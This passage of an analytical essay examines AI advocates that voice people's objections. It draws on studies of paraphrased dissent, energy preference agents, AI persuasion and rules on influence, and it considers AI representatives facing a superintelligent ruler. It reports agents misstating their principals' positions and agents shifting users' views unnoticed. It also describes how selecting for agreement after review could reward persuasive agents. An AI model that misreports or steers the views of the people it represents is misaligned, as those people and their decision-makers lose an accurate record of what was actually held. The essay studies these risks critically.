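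The paraphrases may have been weak. The researchers told the AI to present the junior's message as its own opinion, then "gently" offer an opinion or ask a question. They also told it not to repeat criticisms that someone had already made. That instruction prevents tedious repetition, but it also discourages the AI from raising a junior's objection again when nobody answered it the first time.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because juniors who used the private channel lost their authorship, wording and timing all at once. A clearer test would have the AI post some juniors' exact words and paraphrase others', and tell half the groups that a member had written the message. If juniors still felt unsafe when the AI posted their exact words and said a member had written them, the paraphrasing would not be the cause.

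### One objection, three paraphrases

Suppose a junior member in the promotion task sends the AI this message: "You all want Employee 1 because he's been here longest. Employee 2 won our biggest client this year and nobody has even mentioned it. That isn't fair."

| Paraphrase | What the group reads | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened | "Employee 2 won our biggest client this year." | The complaint about the discussion has gone. The seniors can agree with what is left and carry on. |
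| Softened | "I wonder if we should also look at Employee 2's recent work. What do you think?" | An accusation has become a suggestion, and the client has disappeared. |
| Improved | "Winning a major client is better evidence of leadership than long service, so we should promote Employee 2." | The message now has a general principle and a recommendation, and the junior gave neither. |

Each version makes a different objection, though none corrects a factual mistake or predicts what the junior would think after long reflection. She may only want the seniors to compare the two employees fairly, and might still choose Employee 1 afterwards. If so, the improved version would make a stronger case for something she doesn't want. The softened version is closest to the researchers' instructions, whereas Habermolt's ban on hedging may make an objection more forceful.

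Asking a model to preserve someone's wording may not be enough. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined how models from three providers rewrote personal narratives. The models removed first-person pronouns and contractions, and instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. Transcripts of speech changed most. An "I" in an objection shows the reader that somebody holds the view, so losing it may matter more than it would in a report.

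Models can change the meaning as well as the style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Heavy use of a model also increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. These studies covered essays and narratives, so they don't show how much GPT-4o changed the juniors' objections. Lee and colleagues did not report comparing the private messages with the posts.

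So an advocate that rewords an objection is already choosing which objection to voice. The person it speaks for could tell it whether a paraphrase keeps her meaning, but in this experiment the junior member saw the paraphrase only when the seniors did. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people preview, edit and approve the text and choose when the AI posts it. This would add work in a fast discussion but would be easier where people exchange messages over several days.

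### Whether dissent must be sincere

By hiding that the junior had raised the objection, the system also hid from the seniors that anyone sincerely held it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that someone who knows only their own side of a question has no good grounds for preferring it. He thought the listener needs to hear the opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can. A listener who hears those arguments only from teachers who reject them will never feel the arguments' full force.

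Mill also made an exception for important truths that have no opponents. In that case, he thought people should imagine some and give them the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". He valued sincere opponents partly because they try hardest, so a skilled substitute is better than none. But he thought people should be thankful when a real opponent exists. These groups had one, and the system presented that person's objection as the AI's.

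Psychologists have tested whether a dissenter's sincerity affects listeners when the arguments stay the same. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth recounts an experiment that she and her students began in 1998. Participants used computers to discuss compensation for an injury, and they favoured low payments. Some then read scripted arguments for a high payment from a person who seemed to believe them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the apparently sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

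Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the dissenting comments from a script. The other participants learned that the devil's advocate privately agreed with her assigned position, learned that she disagreed with it, or learned nothing about her view. Afterwards they listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced sincere dissent produced more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even when participants knew she believed what she was saying.

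In that last comparison, the speaker's words and apparent belief were the same, and only the experimenter's request differed. Nemeth suggests that playing a role doesn't show the courage of real dissent, and that people know they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. But the "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice reading a script. The experiment therefore shows that it matters whether listeners believe a dissenter is sincere, but it did not test whether they can detect sincerity.

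A later experiment with 201 employees and managers had a similar result. Three-person groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to look only for information that supported the group's favourite option, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate. But people who really disagree may also know different things and make different arguments, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sincerity as Nemeth's scripts did.

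The juniors' higher satisfaction with AI counterarguments need not contradict Nemeth's findings, even though an AI that follows instructions to disagree is a devil's advocate. She measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it, while Lee and colleagues mainly measured how the group felt to its members. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people, even if the challenger is wrong. An insincere challenge might free a junior in this way without changing the seniors' thinking, which would fit how often the seniors got the decision they wanted.

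The blog post *conviction by proxy* argues that an objection a facilitator reads out for an unnamed member differs from a staged one because somebody in the room means it. The post assumes, without testing it, that listeners become defensive because a devil's advocate seems insincere. Even if that is right, sincerity would make listeners less defensive only if they knew a real person held the objection. The seniors in the paraphrasing groups didn't know this, so they had little reason to treat the junior's sincere objection differently from the AI's routine ones. The minutes of such a meeting would also record an AI's objection and no human dissent.

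Telling the seniors would have let them easily guess who was objecting, since each group had only one junior. In a larger meeting, an advocate could say that a member holds the view without revealing which one. In a group of four, it may have to let the junior choose between staying anonymous and being taken seriously.

### Arguing a better case than the principal holds

Mill wanted people to hear the strongest arguments from those who believe them. An advocate may be unable to offer an argument that is both the strongest available and one the person believes. Suppose the resident objects to the clinic closure because nobody consulted the village, and her advocate notices that the board's estimate of the savings leaves out the cost of extra ambulances. That may be a better argument than hers, but she has never thought about the board's budget, so it isn't something she already believes.

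The advocate would deceive the board if it said that the resident objects because of the ambulance costs, since that isn't her reason. Nemeth's results suggest that the claim could make the objection more credible, but it could also hurt her. The board might correct its estimate, find that the closure still saves money, and conclude that it had answered her. If the chair phoned her about ambulances, she would have nothing to say, and the board might then doubt her real complaint too.

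The advocate could instead report her complaint as hers and raise the ambulance costs as its own argument, not hers. The board might pay less attention to the cost argument, as the seniors did with the AI's posts, but it can check the costs whoever raises them. Her complaint about consultation depends more on someone actually minding, so the advocate should protect the complaint's credibility by keeping other arguments separate from it. The advocate could also show her the figures before the meeting. If she then found the costs a good reason to object, it could truthfully present that reason as hers.

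Nemeth's point about changing a dissenter's mind applies even to an advocate that reports the resident's views exactly. The board can't change the resident's mind by persuading the advocate. But if the advocate takes the board's reply to her and brings back her answer, the board is arguing with the resident herself, who can change her mind.

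## Household energy agents and people who adopt their agent's view

An advocate that relays the board's arguments to the resident can also change her mind. If she then approves a message she would have rejected a week earlier, her approval may be sincere, but it doesn't show that the advocate understood her original view. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, encountered this problem with AI agents that might one day choose people's electricity tariffs and manage their heating.

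### Twelve people and their agents

Fell recruited 12 adults in the United Kingdom, ranging from daily users of language models to people who had barely tried one. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their answers to a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. The participants then corrected their descriptions in online interviews lasting up to an hour. Many of the corrections toned down flattery. One man, described as environmentally responsible, said that whether he really was "is another matter".

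Participants then tested their agents. In one test, each participant said whether suppliers should be allowed to offer a third off annual bills to households that accept a power limit on winter evenings that is too low to run a cooker or a kettle. The agent answered the same question from the description, and the participant compared the two. If the answers differed significantly, the model used the participant's answer to revise the description, and Fell ran the test again if there was time. Sometimes a small revision was enough. But agents kept supporting a social tariff, which gives poorer households a discount, until their descriptions stated outright that the participants preferred other kinds of help.

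Fell classed the final interview comments of eight participants as positive, two as mixed and two as critical. In a later survey, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

### Five new questions

The later survey also described five new situations set in 2035. Fell had the agents respond to them separately, and participants rated their agents without seeing these responses. Some agents took the same side as their principal every time, while at least one took a different side almost every time. Agents matched their principals best on questions where most participants agreed with one another, such as whether households should be able to pay to avoid blackouts. They did worse where participants were divided, which is where an advocate matters most. Mild disagreements between agents and principals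 were common, but there was only one case where one strongly supported something the other strongly opposed.

The agents also differed from the people in consistent ways. Their answers varied less and were more likely to express a strong opinion. Some people chose "neither support nor oppose", but no agent did. The agents wrote about principles such as choice and transparency, while people wrote about family members and daily routines.

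One proposal would slow the charging of all electric cars by a quarter during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. These people worried about needing their car urgently, while their agents wrote about managing the grid. Nobody had discussed car charging in the interviews, so the agents seem to have relied on the model default.

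Another proposal offered households on benefits cheaper electricity if they let the supplier control when their heating ran. One participant opposed it because, without a fail-safe, a sick child might not be able to get warm. That person's agent recognized the worry but supported the proposal on condition that it included safeguards, so a regulator counting responses would have recorded an opponent as a supporter.

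A study of 12 people and one model can't establish how often such errors happen. People also answer unfamiliar questions differently from one week to the next, so even a perfect agent would not have matched every answer. But this inconsistency should produce errors in both directions, so it poorly explains the one-sided disagreements about car charging.

Fell suggests several reasons why participants trusted their agents anyway. They had seen only a few tests, most of which ended well because he had helped them fix the failures. They may have felt proud of having helped to build the agents, and liked how considerate the agents made them sound. They may also have shown the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general description as a personal one, as horoscope readers do. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". Researchers could test the Barnum explanation by showing participants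 unlabelled answers from their own agent and from a stranger's. If participants couldn't tell which answers came from their own agent, their sense of being understood would be weak evidence that the agent knew them.

### How approval can rise without better representation

Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their view to match it. One man opposed automated control of household appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realized that he only minded other people having control and would happily use smart controls himself. The agent seems to have helped him clarify his objection.

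A second case is harder to judge. A participant thought the social tariff should cost more at busy times, partly to discourage people from sitting and watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it can be for households to shift their electricity use. The participant agreed that this would make things harder, and said the agent had captured "everything that I would want". Fell suspects the participant wanted to seem considerate, but the participant may also have learned something from the agent. Researchers who asked only whether people agreed with their agents would count this as a success either way.

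An invented example shows the incentive this creates. A woman answers 100 questions, and her agent, without seeing her answers, predicts 70 of them correctly. She then reviews the agent's answers and adopts its view on 12 of the other 30.

agreement after review = views matched beforehand + views adopted from the agent = 70 + 12 = 82

A developer who measures agreement only after the review will report 82%, although the agent matched only 70% of the person's prior views. Suppose a rival agent matches 60 of her 100 views and persuades her on 25 of the other 40. It scores 85, so a company using this measure would choose the agent that knew her less well. An agent gains the same point whether it predicts one more view or changes one more. The headline figure from the Singapore workshops on end-of-life care also combined predicted and changed views.

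Some of the 12 changes might be improvements, and her ratification means that she accepts the answers now. But ratification alone doesn't show that the agent represented her faithfully before the review, or that it will do so the next time it speaks without asking her. A person may ratify an agent's answers because they were accurate or because the agent influenced her.

### How easily people's views move

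An advocate that drafts an objection for someone to approve acts as a writing assistant, and writing assistants can change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who received suggestions from a model that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

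In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report two further experiments on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, whereas nobody told Fell's agents to favour slower car charging. A person drafting an objection with one of Fell's agents might still shift towards its view in a similar way.

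AI can shift opinions more when it is used to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

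The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at recognizing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So if the resident says her advocate taught her a lot and then drops her objection, she isn't necessarily better informed.

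In these experiments, the AI tried to persuade strangers who had volunteered for a paid study. An advocate should not try to persuade its principal, though it would know that person far better. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A resident who withdraws her objection right after a persuasive conversation might therefore object again by the time the clinic closes.

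### Choosing the agent that knows you less well

Ratification also depends on whether people can tell if an agent represents them well. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a version of this ability with money at stake. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI to choose on their behalf. Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, predicted what each person would choose in 13 new pairs. One was given only the person's past choices, and the other only the instructions.

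The agent that saw past choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that saw instructions was right 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so most of the agents' accuracy came from what people have in common. Participants also picked one of the two agents to choose for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which was not significantly better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so carelessness does not explain the result.

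Participants made this decision without seeing either agent's predictions, and might have chosen better if they had. Choices between lotteries also involve little of the reasoning that goes into an objection. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can tell which agent predicts them better just from how it learned about them.

Ellis and Huang also found that models differ in how much weight they give to what people say. They gave an agent both the instructions and the past choices. When the two pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If the resident objects to video appointments but has used several, an advocate running on one model might report her objection, while one running on another might infer from her behaviour that she doesn't really mind.

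### Whose preferences should judge the change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of AI systems that can change what people want. In the model, an AI's action can change both the state of the world and the state of the person, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each version of the person scores what happens in her own way. The AI influences her if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. By this definition, telling the resident the true journey time can be influence, so the definition doesn't settle which influence is acceptable.

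Suppose the resident's advocate can either file her objection or talk her out of it. These invented scores show how two versions of her would rate each outcome. Filing the objection without arguing represents doing nothing.

| Who is judging | Advocate files the objection | Advocate talks her out of it |
|---|---|---|
| The resident while she still objects | 10 | −10 |
| The resident after she has been persuaded | 0 | 12 |

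An advocate judged by her initial preferences would file the objection, because they rate filing it at 10 and being talked out of it at −10. An advocate judged by her final preferences would talk her out of it, because she would then rate the outcome at 12, whereas if it filed the objection, she would still object at the end and rate the outcome at 10. Judging by final preferences ignores the −10. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of rule "carte blanche" for influence. They point out that language models are usually trained on human feedback in a similar way, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Measuring agreement after review has the same flaw.

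A third rule adds up her scores over time, using whatever preferences she has when each score is counted. Suppose the scores in the table repeat every month, and she still judges the first month as an objector. Talking her out of the objection then leads to one bad month, followed by scores of 12 instead of 10, and becomes the better choice from the twelfth month on. Under this rule, an advocate that will represent someone for years has more to gain from changing her preferences early than one that represents her once.

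But sticking to initial preferences can prevent people from changing for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at the start. Similarly, an advocate tied to the resident's first opinion might never tell her that the board has offered home visits.

They propose a stricter test, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if it had done nothing. Talking the resident out of her objection fails this test, because her current self rates it 20 points lower than filing. Telling her the true journey time and asking what she thinks might pass, if both versions of her would welcome it. In many cases the test would prevent an AI from doing anything. This is a serious drawback for a therapy chatbot, but less so for an advocate,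 which can still usefully file the objection as she stated it.

But no rule based only on these scores can fully separate manipulation from legitimate change, because the table would look the same whether the advocate had frightened the resident or shown her a better plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that two situations with the same mathematical structure can call for different moral judgments.

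### Five limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will change people's preferences and propose five limits on how it does so. These limits differ in whether they allow an advocate to talk the resident out of her objection.

Inner coherence means limiting conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If the resident dislikes confrontation, giving up her objection might reduce this conflict, so the advocate could pass this test. Reflective endorsement depends on whether she would approve of the whole course of events afterwards. Kanwal and Tran judge this by the preferences she has at the end, so persuading her can also cause her to approve of having been persuaded. This is a much weaker test than asking her in advance which of her possible later opinions she would trust.

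Epistemic integrity requires that the AI advocate not add, in expectation, to the factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. That would rule out lying to her about the journey, but it might not stop the advocate from telling her only the facts that favour the closure.

Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. A sudden reversal might break this limit, depending on what the designer compares it with. The shift may look large compared with the effect of an advocate that never argues, but ordinary compared with that of a persuasive human lawyer. Losing one objection could also be a small change relative to everything she cares about, even if it decides what happens to the clinic.

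When the AI is unsure what she wants, it protects her best by keeping her options open. If it doubts her objection, it should still file the objection by the deadline and continue the conversation afterwards, because she can withdraw an objection later but may not be able to reopen a clinic after it closes.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these quantities and where to set the limits. They also admit that using no intervention as the baseline for judging influence can protect preferences that people formed under discrimination or addiction. Villagers who have stopped expecting decent services might not object until someone challenges them.

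### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The constitution's test for whether people's reliance on Claude is healthy is whether they would approve of that reliance on reflection.

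The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a rule headed "Don't have an agenda". It forbids the assistant to steer users towards its own aims, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasizing viewpoints.

An advocate would break both companies' rules if it told the resident about the savings from the closure but hid the risks. The rules would still let it explain both sides fairly, even if this convinced her. That seems right, because she would have changed her mind for reasons she could examine.

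The rules are less useful against a slight bias spread across many honest conversations. Fell's agents showed no sign of a hidden aim, and each answer looked reasonable by itself. The pattern appeared only when he compared the agents. A company could also create an agenda unintentionally. If it kept whichever agents got the most agreement after review, it might select for persuasiveness, and an agent it kept could sincerely report that it had no agenda. The companies would need to measure how their models change people's views, as well as instruct the models not to manipulate anyone.

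### Does representation always shape people's views?

Measuring fidelity to someone's prior views assumes that those views existed before anyone tried to represent them. The political theorists Michael Saward and Lisa Disch challenge this assumption. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Saward describes representation as a claim that someone makes and others can accept or reject. A politician who claims to speak for hard-working families offers those families a picture of themselves, and may help them discover interests they had not thought of as shared. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Disch draws on research showing that people's preferences depend on context. She argues that representatives help form the preferences they represent, so it is a mistake to judge them by how well they follow existing ones.

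On this view, the 70 prior matches in the example have no special authority, because the questionnaire that recorded the woman's prior views may have helped to create them. Kanwal and Tran make a similar point about measurement, citing experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the two rates meant the same thing.

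The argument fits Fell's study fairly well. Few people have settled opinions about electricity tariffs, and the man who worked out that he objected only to outside control had a clearer objection because of his agent. The argument fits McCoy's case much less well. He knew he wanted to maintain his innocence, and his lawyer's description of him as a killer did not help him form that view.

It also doesn't follow that any influence is acceptable. Saward thinks a claim's democratic legitimacy depends on whether the people it concerns accept it, under conditions that let them judge it properly. Ratification therefore matters, but only under those conditions. Disch looks for what she calls reflexivity, which depends on whether a system of representation encourages people to respond to and contest what representatives say about them. Political parties make their claims in public, where rivals can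 attack them. An AI advocate may talk to its principal alone, with no rival to tell her that her first objection was a good one, and the theory doesn't justify the advocate in talking her out of that objection.

### Safeguards that still work

Recording a person's view before the agent argues with her is useful even if Saward and Disch are right. The record only has to show what she said, and why, before this agent influenced her, whether or not that was her true or original view. The developer can then report the 70 and the 82 separately. The developer should also ask some people the same questions twice without showing them an agent's answers, to find out how often people change their answers anyway.

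Recording might make people more attached to their first answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. An advocate could reduce this risk by asking the resident how sure she is and telling her that she can change her mind.

Telling a person that her agent has influenced her probably protects her less than one might hope. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Disclosure may be more useful to other people. The board could read that the resident objected on 3 May and withdrew the objection on 10 May, after her advocate told her about home visits. It could then check that the offer was real and ask whether she still feels the same. A developer could also publish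 how often its agents change people's minds and in which direction, since no single user can see that pattern.

A second agent comes closest to what Disch asks for, because it would contest the first agent's account of the resident. Before she withdrew her objection, the second agent would make the best case for keeping it. But two copies of the same model may favour the same view, and even models from different companies had very similar effects on people in Hewitt and colleagues' study. The second agent would therefore need instructions to defend her original objection, which would make it a devil's advocate. Nemeth found devil's advocates less effective than sincere dissenters, so a neighbour who still opposes the closure might do better. Limiting both agents to short messages would also help, since the AI in the persuasion experiments lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to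 write as briefly and slowly as they did.

Fell suggests presenting such an agent as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy of the person, which might make people more critical of it. He would also let it act on its own only in areas where tests show that it matches the person. Most of his participants wanted the agent to start by giving advice and to act only with their permission, but they also wanted to avoid the trouble of managing their energy use. People who delegate to save time may not read every proposal carefully.

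Because the effects in the persuasion experiments faded, if the resident withdraws her objection after talking to her advocate, the advocate could also wait a few weeks and ask her again before telling the board. If the board's deadline comes first, the advocate could send both her original objection and her later withdrawal, with the dates and what she learned in between.

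## Advocates before a far more capable AI ruler

The resident can question a health board's figures and follow its reasons. Suppose instead that a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, ran the region and decided the clinic's future. It could answer her with arguments she couldn't assess, and what she said might have little influence on it. One proposal is to give every person an AI advocate that can argue at a level closer to the ruler's.

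### A representative for everyone

The proposal builds on worries about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over work and decisions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, argued that most of the problem would disappear if everyone had a capable, loyal AI representative before losing power. The representative would pursue people's interests at their direction and warn them if, for example, voters were about to lose control of their democracy. Greenblatt also wants it to tell people where they might change their minds on reflection, unless they ask it not to. They could reject this advice before anyone speaks for them.

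Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that personal AI agents make the laws. Each citizen's agent would learn its owner's political views, ethical intuitions and spending priorities, then read every bill and vote on it. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on particular questions. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, because the agent would apply expertise that its owner lacks. The agent's votes would often be closer to what its owner would object to if informed than to the objections the owner has stated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* likewise says AI could "extrapolate our political preferences" and advocate for us.

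Lavi's agents would hold power, whereas an advocate before a ruler can only ask. But both depend on someone more powerful. Lavi admits that leaders would have to set up the voting system and then step aside, which people who seek power rarely do. A superintelligent ruler would have to allow the advocates and perhaps supply their computing power. Lavi also worries that people could manipulate the agents through the digital media the agents learn from. A ruler that controlled the news could change how millions of agents vote, even if the people they represent had not changed their minds.

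Some evidence suggests that people would need help to get a fair hearing from an AI. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), language models chose between human-written and model-written texts about products and academic papers, and mostly preferred the model-written ones. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that models share this preference but detected no extra preference for their own writing. The original study used texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have the same preference. If it did, the resident's objection could lose to a model-written reply because of style.

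### Advocates of unequal ability

Jan Kulveit, who worked on the study of AI-AI bias, thinks personal advocates would help but would not prevent disempowerment. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), he points out that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces a stronger legal team, but may still outwit it because both sides think with human brains. Kulveit expects that a cheap model would lose to a company's best model running on as much computing power as the company could buy.

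Companies would also gain more from the change than individuals. A human brain is already good at running one person's life, but a company has to divide decisions among many employees, who lose information and get in each other's way. A company's AI agents could share all their information and follow one plan, while agents that represent people with different goals would find it harder to act together. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He concedes that no one has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the bargains AI systems reach.

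Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a small version of this problem. AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Trading among colleagues is very different from citizens dealing with a ruler, but people with weak advocates might not notice that they were losing.

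The gap in ability also affects which objection an advocate should carry. Someone replying to Greenblatt predicted that a weak representative facing tens of thousands of stronger government models would "get convinced about whatever government wants". An advocate that may revise the resident's position could be talked out of it, whereas one that may only report her words and bring back the answer has no authority to concede anything. Even the second kind would be outmatched if it had to bargain over home visits, so she would need to approve any deal herself.

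Whichever objections an advocate voices, they won't help if the ruler is free to ignore them. A child's lawyer can leave the child's welfare to the judge because the judge has a duty to consider it. Kulveit's state would have a comparable duty to citizens, and the advocates would need some way to enforce it.

### How far the ruler is above people

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks how anyone could sensibly instruct an AI that was as far above people as people are above ants. Such an AI would have options that people have no concepts for. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he illustrates the problem with invented memoirs by humans who serve ants.

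In one memoir, humans may act only in ways that ants would recognize. When a fungus spreads, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council stopped consulting ants long ago. Most of its theories may conflict, but it has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, so an engineer builds the spaceship.

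The Council is trying to work out the ants' idealized wishes. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the Council gave up and maximized the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own view of their best interests, and nothing an ant did could show the Council that it was wrong.

Stated objections would not help the ants much either, since no ant could object to a spaceship. But Conitzer considers a smaller gap too, where AI understands every subject better than people do, yet people could follow its decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts the gap would stay that small. If it did, advocates would be most useful, because they could explain the ruler's plans to people and explain people's objections to the ruler.

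### What only a stated objection can tell the ruler

If a ruler can work out what the resident would object to on reflection, an advocate that works out the same thing tells it nothing new. The advocate has to provide information the ruler lacks, such as the fact that the resident's mother panics in strangers' cars. Conitzer describes a kind of AI that would understand the physical world far better than people do but have no access to what it is like to be human. Such an AI would need a great deal of this information.

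A superintelligent ruler might also be able to predict what she will say, but it can check that prediction against what she actually says. If it expected her to accept the closure and she objects, it learns that it has misunderstood her. Nobody can observe her idealized objection, so a mistaken forecast of it might never be discovered. An advocate that replaces her words with a forecast therefore removes evidence that could have exposed the ruler's error.

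Defenders of idealized objections can reply that a ruler capable of thinking carefully about a village clinic may not do so. An advocate's forecast of what people would object to on reflection might prompt the ruler to reconsider. But this helps only if the advocate's forecast can differ from the ruler's, and an advocate built in much the same way may miss the same objections.

Suppose, in a variation on the clinic example, that the 25-minute journey assumes a car, but the resident's mother doesn't drive and the bus takes an hour. The resident is now right, and the ruler has overlooked the bus. An advocate that relied on the same map as the ruler would "correct" the resident's figure and so remove the warning about the ruler's mistake.

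Today's models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. The paper also found that a model grading another model accepts wrong answers that match its own and gives no credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. A ruler that judged objections against its own beliefs would reject the resident's hour for the same reason.

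Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasting. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from how Spiro measured errors, since two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. Still, both studies suggest that buying an advocate from a different company would give limited protection.

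Greenblatt's other main proposal is to require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that many suppliers could compete to offer the most loyal version. This might add some variety and could remove a model's bias in favour of the company that made it, but it would do less to fix mistakes that nearly all models make.

A stated objection can also matter even if the ruler learns nothing from it. McCoy's refusal to admit guilt counted because the decision was his, whether or not it was wise. If a ruler honoured only the refusals it thought people would stand by on reflection, they could refuse only what it already agreed they should refuse.

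The dead ant colonies show the harm this right could do. If people could veto every policy they didn't understand, a ruler might be unable to give them a cure they would later be grateful for. A veto is easiest to defend over a person's own body or home. The resident's objection to the closure also affects other patients, so the ruler should have to answer her, but she shouldn't be able to block the plan.

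### Two ways of filtering 300 objections

If everyone had an advocate that withheld any objection it thought its principal would drop on reflection, the advocates would filter which objections reached the ruler. In a hypothetical example, a ruler announces a plan that affects 1,000 people. Of these, 100 object for a sound reason that the ruler has missed, 200 object by mistake, and 700 don't object.

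| What reaches the ruler | Sound objections | Mistaken objections | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stated objection | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Objections kept by a good filter | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Objections kept by a filter with the ruler's blind spot | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The good filter is an improvement because it removes nine tenths of the mistakes and loses only a tenth of the warnings. The filter with the blind spot removes just as many mistakes but also loses nine tenths of the warnings. With that filter, the ruler would hear from 3% of the population instead of 30%, and the objections it heard would be no better on average than the unfiltered ones.

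An auditor who measured only what share of the mistaken objections each filter removed might not notice the difference, since both would score 90%. Letting the ruler decide which objections were mistaken would be worse. It might consider all 300 mistaken, because it had missed the reason behind the sound ones. It would then credit the good filter with removing 190 bad objections and the other with removing 270, so it would choose the filter that shared its blind spot.

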